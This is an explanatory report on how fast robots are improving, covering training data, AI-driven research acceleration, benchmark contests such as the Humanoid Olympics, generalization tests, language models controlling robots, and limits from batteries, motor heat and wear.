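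Simulation already takes a lot of computing. NVIDIA built world models, which generate video of how a scene might develop, and used them to produce training data for its GR00T-N1 robot model. The largest world model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Epoch's trend value for the robot models themselves. Epoch leaves out computing used to generate data, so the 1% figure understates how much computing companies already use to teach robots.

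Teleoperation could also put robots to work, and start them collecting data, before they can work alone. 1X plans to have its staff take over a customer's robot when it can't do a chore, and to train the software on what they do. Steve Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report's publisher, argues that 1X should embrace this as a business, since customers could pay for remote cleaning long before the robot is autonomous. He cites an estimate that home cleaning was worth roughly $386 billion worldwide in 2024. But Crowe places reliable autonomy "in the distant future". A robot that needs five minutes for three dishes is also too slow to take much of that market.

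Brooks's objection applies to all of these remedies, because a million hours of data may not help if it contains nothing about touch. The roboticist replies in the essay that everyone in the field knows this. Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors in its hands. NEO can estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. Cameras mounted on the hand can show an object deforming, and models trained on one widely used pair of research arms rely heavily on such cameras.

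This answers the objection that robots lack the sensors, but only partly answers the objection that they lack the data. When an operator can't feel what the robot touches, the recording contains touch signals that the operator wasn't responding to, so imitating it teaches a network little about how to use them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a robot practising alone can respond to its own sensors and keep whatever works. According to the essay, recent methods that include such practice have reached success rates of up to 100% on particular tasks.

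### Learning from less data

Researchers could make robots that need less data instead of finding more. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI will work out how. People show that this is possible, because they learn a job from far fewer examples than a neural network needs, an advantage that researchers call sample efficiency.

Once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, Forethought expects them to improve AI software, with each improvement helping them find the next. This software intelligence explosion would happen in data centres and require no robots. It would produce learning methods that need no more data than people do, whether through better training, learning on the job, practice data that the AI generates itself, or some entirely new approach. A modest amount of real-world data would then be enough. If 1,000 people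 in each occupation wore head cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation.

Whether better AI will make better robots depends mostly on whether methods that AI developed on digital tasks would work on physical ones. Neural networks are notoriously bad at transferring what they have learned, but Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method, AlphaZero, was used to train networks for both games. The transformer, a network design developed for text, is now also used for images, sound and robot control. People do string theory with learning abilities that evolved for life on the savanna. AI companies could also deliberately look for methods that transfer, by developing them on coding and mathematics, testing them on accounting software,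 World of Warcraft and a few physical tasks, and keeping only those that worked on all of them.

The example from evolution, however, is of transfer from physical work to abstract work, if Moravec is right that people do string theory with brains that evolved mainly for seeing and moving. Robots would need the opposite transfer. If a child learns to clear a table quickly partly because of what it inherited, a method tuned on code and games might lack that inheritance. The transformer is a better precedent because it did spread from text to robots, although the robots that use it are still clumsy.

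Brooks's objection to video would still hold, but a robot that learned efficiently wouldn't have to rely on video. It could watch people do the job and then practise with its own hands, which wouldn't take long if it needed 20 attempts instead of 20,000. Brooks would then have to show that robots' own sensors are inadequate, which is a claim about hardware. Newman's report that no advanced touch sensor survives heavy use is some evidence for that claim.

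Forethought acknowledges several weaknesses in its argument. It is unclear whether language models' training has become more sample-efficient over time. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. No such library will exist for methods they invent, so they may become worse at research each time they switch to a new method. Companies may also refuse to share data about how their staff work. Forethought expects such obstacles to slow the process but not stop it, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. AI that had learned plumbing would still need a robot with hands capable of doing the work.

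### How much research AI already does

Forethought's argument depends on AI becoming good at AI research, and the forecasters have recent evidence of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how much work the company's own researchers hand to AI agents. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they improved from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better.

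The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. When asked about ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the model's successor.

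There is also some evidence that this help speeds up AI development. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

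Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist who expects very rapid progress anyway, also saw no sign of acceleration in September. METR's later figure counts against that observation, but it doesn't refute the calculation, since progress can speed up for a while without becoming a self-sustaining explosion.

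If Naam is right, Forethought's route to efficient learning becomes much slower. The forecasters could still argue more modestly that AI agents will do a growing share of robotics research and so bring better robots sooner. Coefficient Giving wants people to study how plausible it is that AI will cause sudden progress in robotics.

### Experiments at the speed of the physical world

An AI researcher with enough chips can run a thousand experiments at once, but a robot experiment can go only as fast as the arm moves, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. *ENPIRE* (2026), by researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, tested whether coding agents could do robotics research on real robots.

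An agent first prepares the experiment with some human feedback, writing software that returns the objects to a starting position and judges whether each attempt succeeded. For inserting a pin, the check combined visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. The agent then works alone. It reads research papers, proposes a change to the robot's training, tries it on the robot, studies the failures and tries again. Eight agents, each with its own two-armed robot station, shared what they learned through ordinary version-control software.

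The agents trained robots to insert pins, cut cable ties and push a T-shaped block into a marked position, with success rates of up to 99%. They also used their experience with pins to fit graphics cards into a computer. *ENPIRE* gives the 99% rate as "pass@8", which normally means that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so a robot that succeeded in only 44% of independent attempts would score 99%. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, however, the robot reached 100% on the pins, and did so faster than with a comparable method that kept a person involved.

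Using eight agents with eight times the equipment made the research only two to two and a half times as fast as using one agent. The time fell from about five hours to two for the block task, and from over 90 minutes to about 40 for the pins. One reason the gain was so small is that the robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and summarised one another's results. This supports the forecasters' case, because faster AI would get more out of the same machines.

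Other results favour the critics. All three coding agents that the researchers compared solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of the objects were less predictable. The agents ran on models that their makers have since surpassed, so newer ones might do better. Newer models would probably help less with the limited choice of tasks, since each had to be one that a robot could reset and a computer could score. An arm can pull a pin out and start again, but it can't undo the frying of an egg, and no camera can reliably judge whether a nursing-home resident was comfortable while a robot lifted her.

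Better hardware takes longer still. *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by a group of robotics researchers, classes hardware design as mostly slow work. Coding agents have started to help by describing parts in code, but the researchers still have to wait for components, sometimes for weeks. AI could design a better robot hand in an afternoon, but engineers would then have to build it, test it until it broke and find out why. A new hand also improves only the robots built or refitted with it, whereas new software can reach every compatible robot within hours of its release.

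## How well robots handle unfamiliar objects and places

On August 25, 2026, a humanoid robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. It won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 humanoids competed. The winning time for 1,500 metres fell in a year from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. The new time is more than a minute faster than the human record.

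Robots remain much worse at handling objects than at acrobatics. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that robots can do acrobatics that are very hard for people, but "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very difficult for them. He added that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive.

The two sides disagree mostly about generalization, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. AI needs it to outperform people at every task, because plumbers and nurses rarely meet exactly the same situation twice. AI would also need it to survive without people, since machines break in ways that nobody has demonstrated to a robot. Generalization matters less for whether AI could overpower people, which might not require robots at all.

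### Why sprinting is easier than picking up a can

Running fast is physically demanding for a robot, which must coordinate many joints, keep its balance and push hard against the ground. But the surroundings are simple. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that the track is predictable and the finish line doesn't suddenly change shape. Running, like dancing, is also easy to practise in simulation.

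To pick up a can, a robot has to find it in the camera image, judge how far away it is, bring its fingers to either side and squeeze hard enough to hold the can without crushing it. A running robot that puts a foot down slightly out of place can often correct itself on the next step, but a gripper that is slightly out of place knocks the can over, leaving a scene that the robot's training may not have covered. Rivière and Denain (2026) similarly note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass cannot.

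Cloth is harder for robots to handle because it has no fixed shape. Fung notes that if a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt moves too, and a sleeve may be hidden under another garment.

The sprint times are therefore good evidence about robots' motors and balance, but not about their hands or perception. The Games included some practical events, such as unplugging a charger, but experts told Fortune (2026) that humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research.

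### The Humanoid Olympics

The first Games, in 2025, disappointed Benjie Holson, who now works at OpenAI. He thought people cared more about robots doing their chores. In September 2025, he proposed his own contest of fifteen tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and filmed himself doing them. By late December, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed ten of the tasks, which are marked with a dagger in the table.

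| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through † |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt † | Turn a sock inside out † | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and do up a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels † | Make a peanut butter sandwich † | Open a lock with a key † |
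| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of matched socks | Pick up mock dog waste with a bag † | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge † | Wash peanut butter off its own hand † | Wash a greasy pan † |

To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

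*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained robots to do new tasks. The company started with π0.6, a vision-language-action model already trained on many other robot tasks, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of each new task. Most tasks took hundreds of demonstrations, recorded in less than nine hours. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

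The robot was physically unable to do two of the gold-medal tasks. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules prohibited. Other teams won two more medals, IHMC Robotics for getting a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds and Sunday Robotics for rolling the socks.

Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, trained on pictures and text but not previously on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through. So knowledge from the internet was not enough by itself, and practice on other physical tasks helped a great deal with these, which is what forecasters expect if robots are to improve as language models did.

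These results came much sooner than Holson had predicted. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and had chosen several because he thought they needed abilities that robots lacked, such as a sense of force for spreading peanut butter and many-fingered hands for turning a sock inside out. The robots managed with cameras and simple pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts", Holson wrote in a passage reprinted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a wrist camera records the bread sinking under the knife, and the network can infer from this how hard the robot is pressing.

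This is evidence against Brooks's view that dexterity depends heavily on touch, at least for chores like these. It doesn't refute that view, because a robot with touch sensors might work faster than one that relies on vision alone, and might fail less than half the time.

A robot can win a medal with a single good video, even if all its other attempts fail. The robots had also practised each task beforehand, often with the same objects shown in the video. Holson said that the sock robot might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock. In his experience, each step towards generalization takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months. Even so, the results led him to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

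By April 2026 a Chinese company, Robot Era, said it had beaten Physical Intelligence at three of the tasks. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, Robot Era's robot peeled an orange with its bare hands in 1 minute 47 seconds and opened a lock in 49 seconds despite glare on the keyhole. It also turned a sock inside out after 120 training examples, compared with Physical Intelligence's 176. This is the company's own account and gives no success rates, but if the robot did peel the orange as described, robots can now do one of the tasks that had seemed to need better hands.

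In January, Holson published fifteen harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some need speed, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others need dexterity, such as opening a granola bar, finding page 67 in a paperback, sorting a hand of cards without showing it and separating an egg yolk using the shell. The robot must make a bed, fit a sheet and put a cover on a duvet, for which it has 46 minutes. It must also carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the trash, buckle itself into a car, clean up a ketchup spill completely, and fry an egg and serve it without breaking the yolk. In early September, Understanding AI knew of no solution to any of them.

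That long silence mildly supports the critics, since robots completed the first set of tasks so quickly that one might have expected them to complete at least the next bronze tasks by summer. But it is weak evidence about what robots can do, because companies may have had higher priorities than winning another medal from a blogger.

### Where robots work unaided

In a February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain judged how close autonomous robots of any shape were to doing each of 14 tasks in practice. The review covers ordinary work as well as challenge tasks.

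| Readiness | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |
| In pilot use | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
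| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robot navigation is well ahead of manipulation. The only handling task in commercial use is in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks items off storage shelves and packs them away, handles items ranging from books to a bag of Skittles at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

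The best furniture-building robot could hold and position one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. No robot except specialised kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad.

Robots have folded laundry more reliably when the items were similar. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry. Napkins and towels are all much alike, but clothes vary more. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took at least ten times as long as a person would need.

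Speed often matters less than it seems. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day can be slower than a worker on each item and still finish as many, and nobody minds if the laundry takes half an hour while they are out. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, their word for generalization, which companies rarely demonstrate.

Two results were promising exceptions. π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes and then tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained in those same rooms. If data from about a hundred homes is enough to prepare a robot for a new one, Holson's tenfold rule is too pessimistic for this kind of change. But the robot often needed more than one try, and adapting to a new room may be easier than adapting to objects in a new condition. Nobody had tested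 whether a robot that can clean plates can also deal with dried-on food or load a nearly full dishwasher.

A robot that can load a dishwasher in a demonstration may still be far from doing it reliably. Figure's humanoid has loaded one, added detergent and started the wash, working only about 40% slower than a person, though it handled no cutlery. But Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks it is easier to send people to the Moon than to develop a humanoid that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher.

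### What was new to the robot

Since that review, several companies have announced robots that generalize better. The announcements are hard to compare because "new" may refer to the room, the object, the task or the robot's body.

At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist showed two robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again in an exhibition hall where they had not trained. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that the demonstration was the most impressive thing they saw there, which suggests that a change of setting had easily disrupted earlier robots. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, said that his company had basically solved the problem of new backgrounds, but he was less confident about new objects. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not be able to do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

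Learning new tasks would be a bigger advance. In August, Generalist said its latest model could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. A few days later, Skild AI said its S1 model could do so from a single video, for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. This would be a very large improvement on the 176 demonstrations for one sock if it holds for tasks quite unlike those in training, but a small one if the new task is folding a slightly different towel.

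The same doubt applies to Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, which reportedly shows early signs of compositional generalization, meaning that it combines skills it has learned into behaviour it hasn't practised. Live in the Future's *Robotics* says that π0.7 was trained on roughly a millionth as much data as language models had been trained on before they showed something similar, and considers two explanations. Robots may learn more from each example than language models do, or π0.7 may only be filling in gaps between tasks that closely resemble one another.

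According to Rivière and Denain, Skild's software also adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs, and robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 kept working through physical disturbances that would have stopped a robot running a fixed program. This adaptability would be useful to a machine far from a repair shop, but it doesn't show that the robot would recognise an unfamiliar object.

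The companies disagree about how much robots can learn from the internet. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* explains that Physical Intelligence builds on models already trained on text and images, while Generalist trains its own from scratch for robots. This matters to the wider dispute because, if Physical Intelligence's approach prevails, each improved vision-language model gives robots a better starting point. With Generalist's approach, progress in language models would help robots less directly, mostly by helping robot developers.

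### How far success falls when something changes

The most informative test would take a robot that succeeds in familiar conditions, change one of those conditions and measure how much its performance drops. Such tests are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that researchers need either large simulations or real robots. RoboArena, a public ranking, relies on volunteers to compare pairs of robot models, and some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

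According to Rivière and Denain, a Google DeepMind robot tied shoelaces in 70% of attempts when the shoe started in an easy arrangement. From a messier start it succeeded in 40%, even though the researchers had given it 3,000 demonstrations of the messy version and 2,000 of the easy one.

*Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), tested MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that performs well on a standard set of 40 simulated tasks, most of them in kitchens. The researchers wrote three new tasks set in scenes from the same collection, and MolmoAct completed none of them. The objects and surroundings were familiar, so the model failed because it had to do something different with them. Three tasks are few, and MolmoAct is not the strongest model of its kind, but good results on familiar tasks can hide this kind of failure.

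*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a widely cited finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed only 48% of the time on chores that sound just as difficult, after hours of practice on each. Failure rates are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the robots attempted and how much they had trained for them.

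### Language models in charge of robots

If intelligence is the main thing robots lack, as many forecasters think, a very capable language model might supply it. Berman and colleagues tested this by giving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI control of several robots, most of them simulated. The models' control ranged from setting the forces in each joint to giving general commands to separate software that could already make the robot walk or grasp.

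The models did badly at low-level control. On tasks such as moving a simulated arm to put a plate on a stove, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several never succeeded. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers had even paused the simulation while the models computed their next commands, because balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second and the models could produce less than one.

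The language models did much better when other software handled the movements, but they weren't always good supervisors. On the 40 familiar tasks, every model did worse when overseeing MolmoAct than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often. But on the three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share. An intelligent supervisor seems to help most with tasks the robot wasn't trained to do, and the forecasters' argument depends on it helping with those.

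The researchers also had models direct a real four-legged robot around an office, and many of the failures were errors of perception. In one test, the robot had to find a table marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but incorrectly located it to one side and walked the robot straight into it. The robot's leg caught on the can and dragged it for a couple of metres. In a busier corridor, the same model turned the robot towards some plants and a water cooler instead of towards the open space.

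No model could complete a loop of the office hallways. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others acted as if they had already turned into it. These mistakes are surprising in systems that can write a robot's software, and they support Moravec's observation that perception is harder than it feels.

Small aids made a large difference, though. A compass showing which way the robot was facing improved every model's navigation. On a set of ten arm tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. So the models often lacked basic spatial information that ordinary sensors could provide. The models also improved quickly. The combined score across the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, so the worst results may soon be out of date.

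One practice run was enough for Mythos Preview to do well when it was given a map of a short L-shaped hallway and asked to plan the whole route in advance. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 got through even once after twenty runs.

### How small errors add up

Long jobs are hard because every step is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps don't affect one another, and any failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For a task of 50 steps:

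| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time looks good in a short video but would be almost useless for a job of 50 steps that depend on one another. Folding napkins suits robots partly because each failure affects only one napkin. At DYNA's 99.4% success rate, a robot fails on about five napkins in 850. If a job had 50 steps that all had to succeed, a robot with the same success rate at each step would finish it only about 74% of the time.

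In January 2026 Figure announced that its Helix 02 software had carried out a four-minute, 61-action household task. A robot that couldn't correct its mistakes would need a success rate of about 98.9% on each action to have a 50% chance of finishing such a task. One successful run isn't enough to establish the robot's actual success rate, but it does suggest that the robot either makes few mistakes or recovers from them.

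A robot is much more likely to finish a long task if it can recover from mistakes. If it notices each failed step and gets one more try, with the same 95% chance of success, it fails both times in only 0.25% of steps. Its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 88%. Better AI could plausibly help, because noticing a mistake and choosing another approach depend largely on perception and judgment. But the 88% figure holds only if a second attempt is possible and no more likely to fail than the first. A robot can't retry a step after dropping and breaking a glass, and if it misjudges an unfamiliar latch once, it will probably misjudge it again.

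Companies can also let people deal with the failures. Amazon's robot requests help, and a customer quoted on Physical Intelligence's website says π0.6 has reduced fatigue in its "remote intervention team". A robot that needs a person for a minute a day may still do the job more cheaply than a worker. Self-sufficient AI would have no people to help it, so its robots would need to recover from failures by themselves or with each other's help.

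### Results that would move each side

The most troubling result for critics would be a robot that does an hour of mixed housework in, say, a hundred homes it has never entered, with no remote operator and nearly the same success rate as in the homes where it trained. The test would have to count every attempt, because one uncut video wouldn't be enough, and include ordinary problems such as poor lighting, a jammed drawer and a dishwasher with strange controls. Fung's questions for a household robot would be good things to measure: can it handle an unfamiliar object, does it notice its own mistakes, and how long does it work before someone has to step in?

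Forecasts that AI will soon defeat humans at any task would look weaker if robots kept improving at tasks they have practised but needed as much training as before for each new one. Claims that robots can learn a task from one demonstration make this easy to check. If the claims are right, by the end of 2027 outsiders should be able to show such a robot a task they choose and see it usually succeed. If it still needs hundreds of examples, even when directed by much better language models, a lack of intelligence was probably not the main obstacle.

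If robots completed Holson's second set of tasks, that would be less decisive than either, unless they did it without weeks of practice on the same bed and eggs.

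## Power, heat, wear and repair

A robot that can fold one shirt may be unable to fold shirts all day, because its battery runs down, its motors overheat or a cable works loose. A machine's duty cycle is the share of time it spends working rather than charging, cooling or being repaired. A low duty cycle counts most against the prediction that AI will soon do every task better and more cheaply than people, because a robot that works a third of the time has only a third as many hours to earn back its price as one that works constantly. It also counts against the prediction that AI could survive without people, because something would have to repair the machines. It affects whether AI could overpower people only if doing so requires robots to run for days in the field.

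### Batteries

A robot's run time depends on how much energy its battery stores and how fast the robot uses it:

hours = watt-hours ÷ watts

According to Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development*, the Figure 03 humanoid stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and runs for five hours, so it must use about 460 watts on average. When Figure had these robots sort packages for days, a charge lasted about four hours, which implies about 575 watts. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a run time of four hours for its Atlas humanoid, or two hours with heavy lifting. The specification sheet doesn't list the battery's capacity, but heavy lifting must double the average power because it halves the run time.

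| Robot | Battery | Run time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, maker's figure | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 W |
| Figure 03, sorting packages | 2.3 kWh | about 4 hours | about 575 W |
| Atlas, ordinary work | not published | 4 hours | unknown |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | not published | 2 hours | twice as much |

Smaller batteries are common. EngineAI's full-size T800 has a 1.22-kilowatt-hour battery, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). If the T800 used as little power as Figure claims for its own robot, it would run for about 2 hours 40 minutes.

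*Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) cites an estimate by the battery maker LG Energy Solution that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while an industrial shift lasts eight to twelve. A larger battery is hard to add because it has to fit inside the torso and the robot has to carry it. The battery must also supply sudden bursts of power, since walking, balancing and lifting use many motors at once.

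Figure 03's battery holds about 2,000 kilocalories, roughly what an adult eats in a day. A person uses that energy at an average of about 100 watts, sleep included, while the robot uses it up in four or five hours. People also carry large reserves in body fat, which stores about 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, nearly four times the capacity of the robot's battery. This comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, because people who do heavy labour eat more than 2,000 kilocalories and their muscles turn only about a quarter of that energy into movement. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a full charge for the robot costs only about 35 cents.

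Inside a factory, swapping batteries mostly solves the problem of short battery life. Atlas walks to a charging station and replaces its own battery in three minutes. An empty battery recharges in an hour and a half, so two are enough to keep the robot running, and swaps take up only about 1% of its time. Figure 03 recharges through its feet at up to 2 kilowatts, which takes at least 70 minutes. If it works for four hours between charges, it is available about 78% of the time. Short battery life is a more serious obstacle on a farm, a building site or a battlefield, where the charging station may be hours away.

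### Why motors overheat

An electric motor produces turning force, or torque, by passing current through copper windings. The windings resist the current, which heats them:

heat per second = current² × resistance

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and its heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times as much heat. Holding a load still is hard on a robot for this reason. A shelf supports a box without using energy, but a robot arm needs current the whole time, and because nothing is moving, all the electricity becomes heat.

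In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured motor heating in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They report that a hip motor produces about 49 watts of heat when the joint exerts 10 newton-metres of torque, and 198 watts at 20 newton-metres. Copper's resistance rises with temperature, so the same torque produces nearly a quarter more heat at 85 °C than at 25 °C. Heat escapes slowly from the tightly packed leg, and the Go2 shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C.

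Better components can delay overheating. In a test for *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers put a heavy load on a small walking robot and commanded its jammed joints to keep pushing. One knee motor cut out after about 30 minutes. A version with stronger motors and a heat sink lasted the full hour of the test.

Some humanoid robots have overheated within minutes. *TWIST* (2025) describes a system from Stanford and Simon Fraser University in which a humanoid copies a human operator's whole-body movements. Its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that involved crouching. The motors must produce more torque to hold the body up when the knees are bent, because straight legs carry much of the weight through their structure.

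Reyk Knuhtsen, who leads robotics research at the firm SemiAnalysis, has described a similar pattern in the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, and then had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour. That is a duty cycle of 8% to 14%. After improvements to the design, operators get 5 to 15 minutes of work with 10 minutes of rest:

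5 ÷ (5 + 10) = 33%

15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 60%

In an eight-hour shift, such a robot would work for between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes. These rough numbers come from a podcast and may not apply to more expensive robots, because Unitree keeps its prices low partly by using cheaper components.

Heat also limited a G1 that ran at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that at first the robot's heat protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The team attached plates to carry heat away, trained the running software to use less torque at the hips, and made the robot slow down when it got too hot. It then finished the 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds, with the electronics that drive its motors 11 degrees below the cut-off. Only seven of the 35 entrants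 finished that race, though heat may not be why the others failed to finish.

### How much software can do about heat

Ségas and colleagues greatly reduced overheating in a Go2 robot by changing only its software. Carrying 5 kilograms at one metre per second, the robot shut down after 19 minutes under an ordinary learned controller. With their new controller, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its average power use fell from 244 watts to 142.

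The researchers trained the controller in simulation by reinforcement learning. Each practice run lasts seconds, but motors take tens of minutes to heat up, so a reward for staying cool would have taught the controller very little. The researchers instead built a mathematical model of how heat spreads through the robot. From a single stride, the model predicts the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. The training penalised gaits that would make the hottest motors too hot, and the robot learned to walk upright instead of crouching.

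The jump from 19 minutes to 174 exaggerates what the new method adds. In simulation, with the same load, the ordinary controller's hottest motor was heading for 131 °C. A simple penalty for using torque brought that down to 80 °C, already below the cut-off, and the new method brought it to 72 °C. Much of the improvement therefore came from training the robot to use less torque. This means some robots overheat partly because they lack fairly simple software, which still favours the forecasters. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports a smaller gain for another four-legged robot carrying a load, from about 7 minutes to over 27.

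Quicker decisions would also help. In the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, the team behind *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) skipped the stairs on its first run, although it had 26 minutes to spare. The robot would have had to stand on the stairs with one leg raised while its remote operators decided its next move, and its motors would have overheated.

Software can choose a better posture, but a robot still needs better motors to handle heavy loads. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIPAL*, suggest that engineers can already build them. Their 8.9-kilogram arm held 20 kilograms for a minute. From thermal measurements, they calculate that it could hold nearly any load for longer than the published limits for human arms, which also tire. But the arm has no hand, and a dexterous hand needs many small motors close together, which leaves much less room to get rid of heat.

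### Breakdowns in factories

Some faults appear only after long use. A few of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to collapse after a while in the field. One leg would fail as the robot crouched, then work perfectly once the robot stood up again. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

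The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so no short demonstration would have revealed it. Engineers could find such faults sooner by running test legs day and night, but even with AI's help they would have to wait for the parts to wear.

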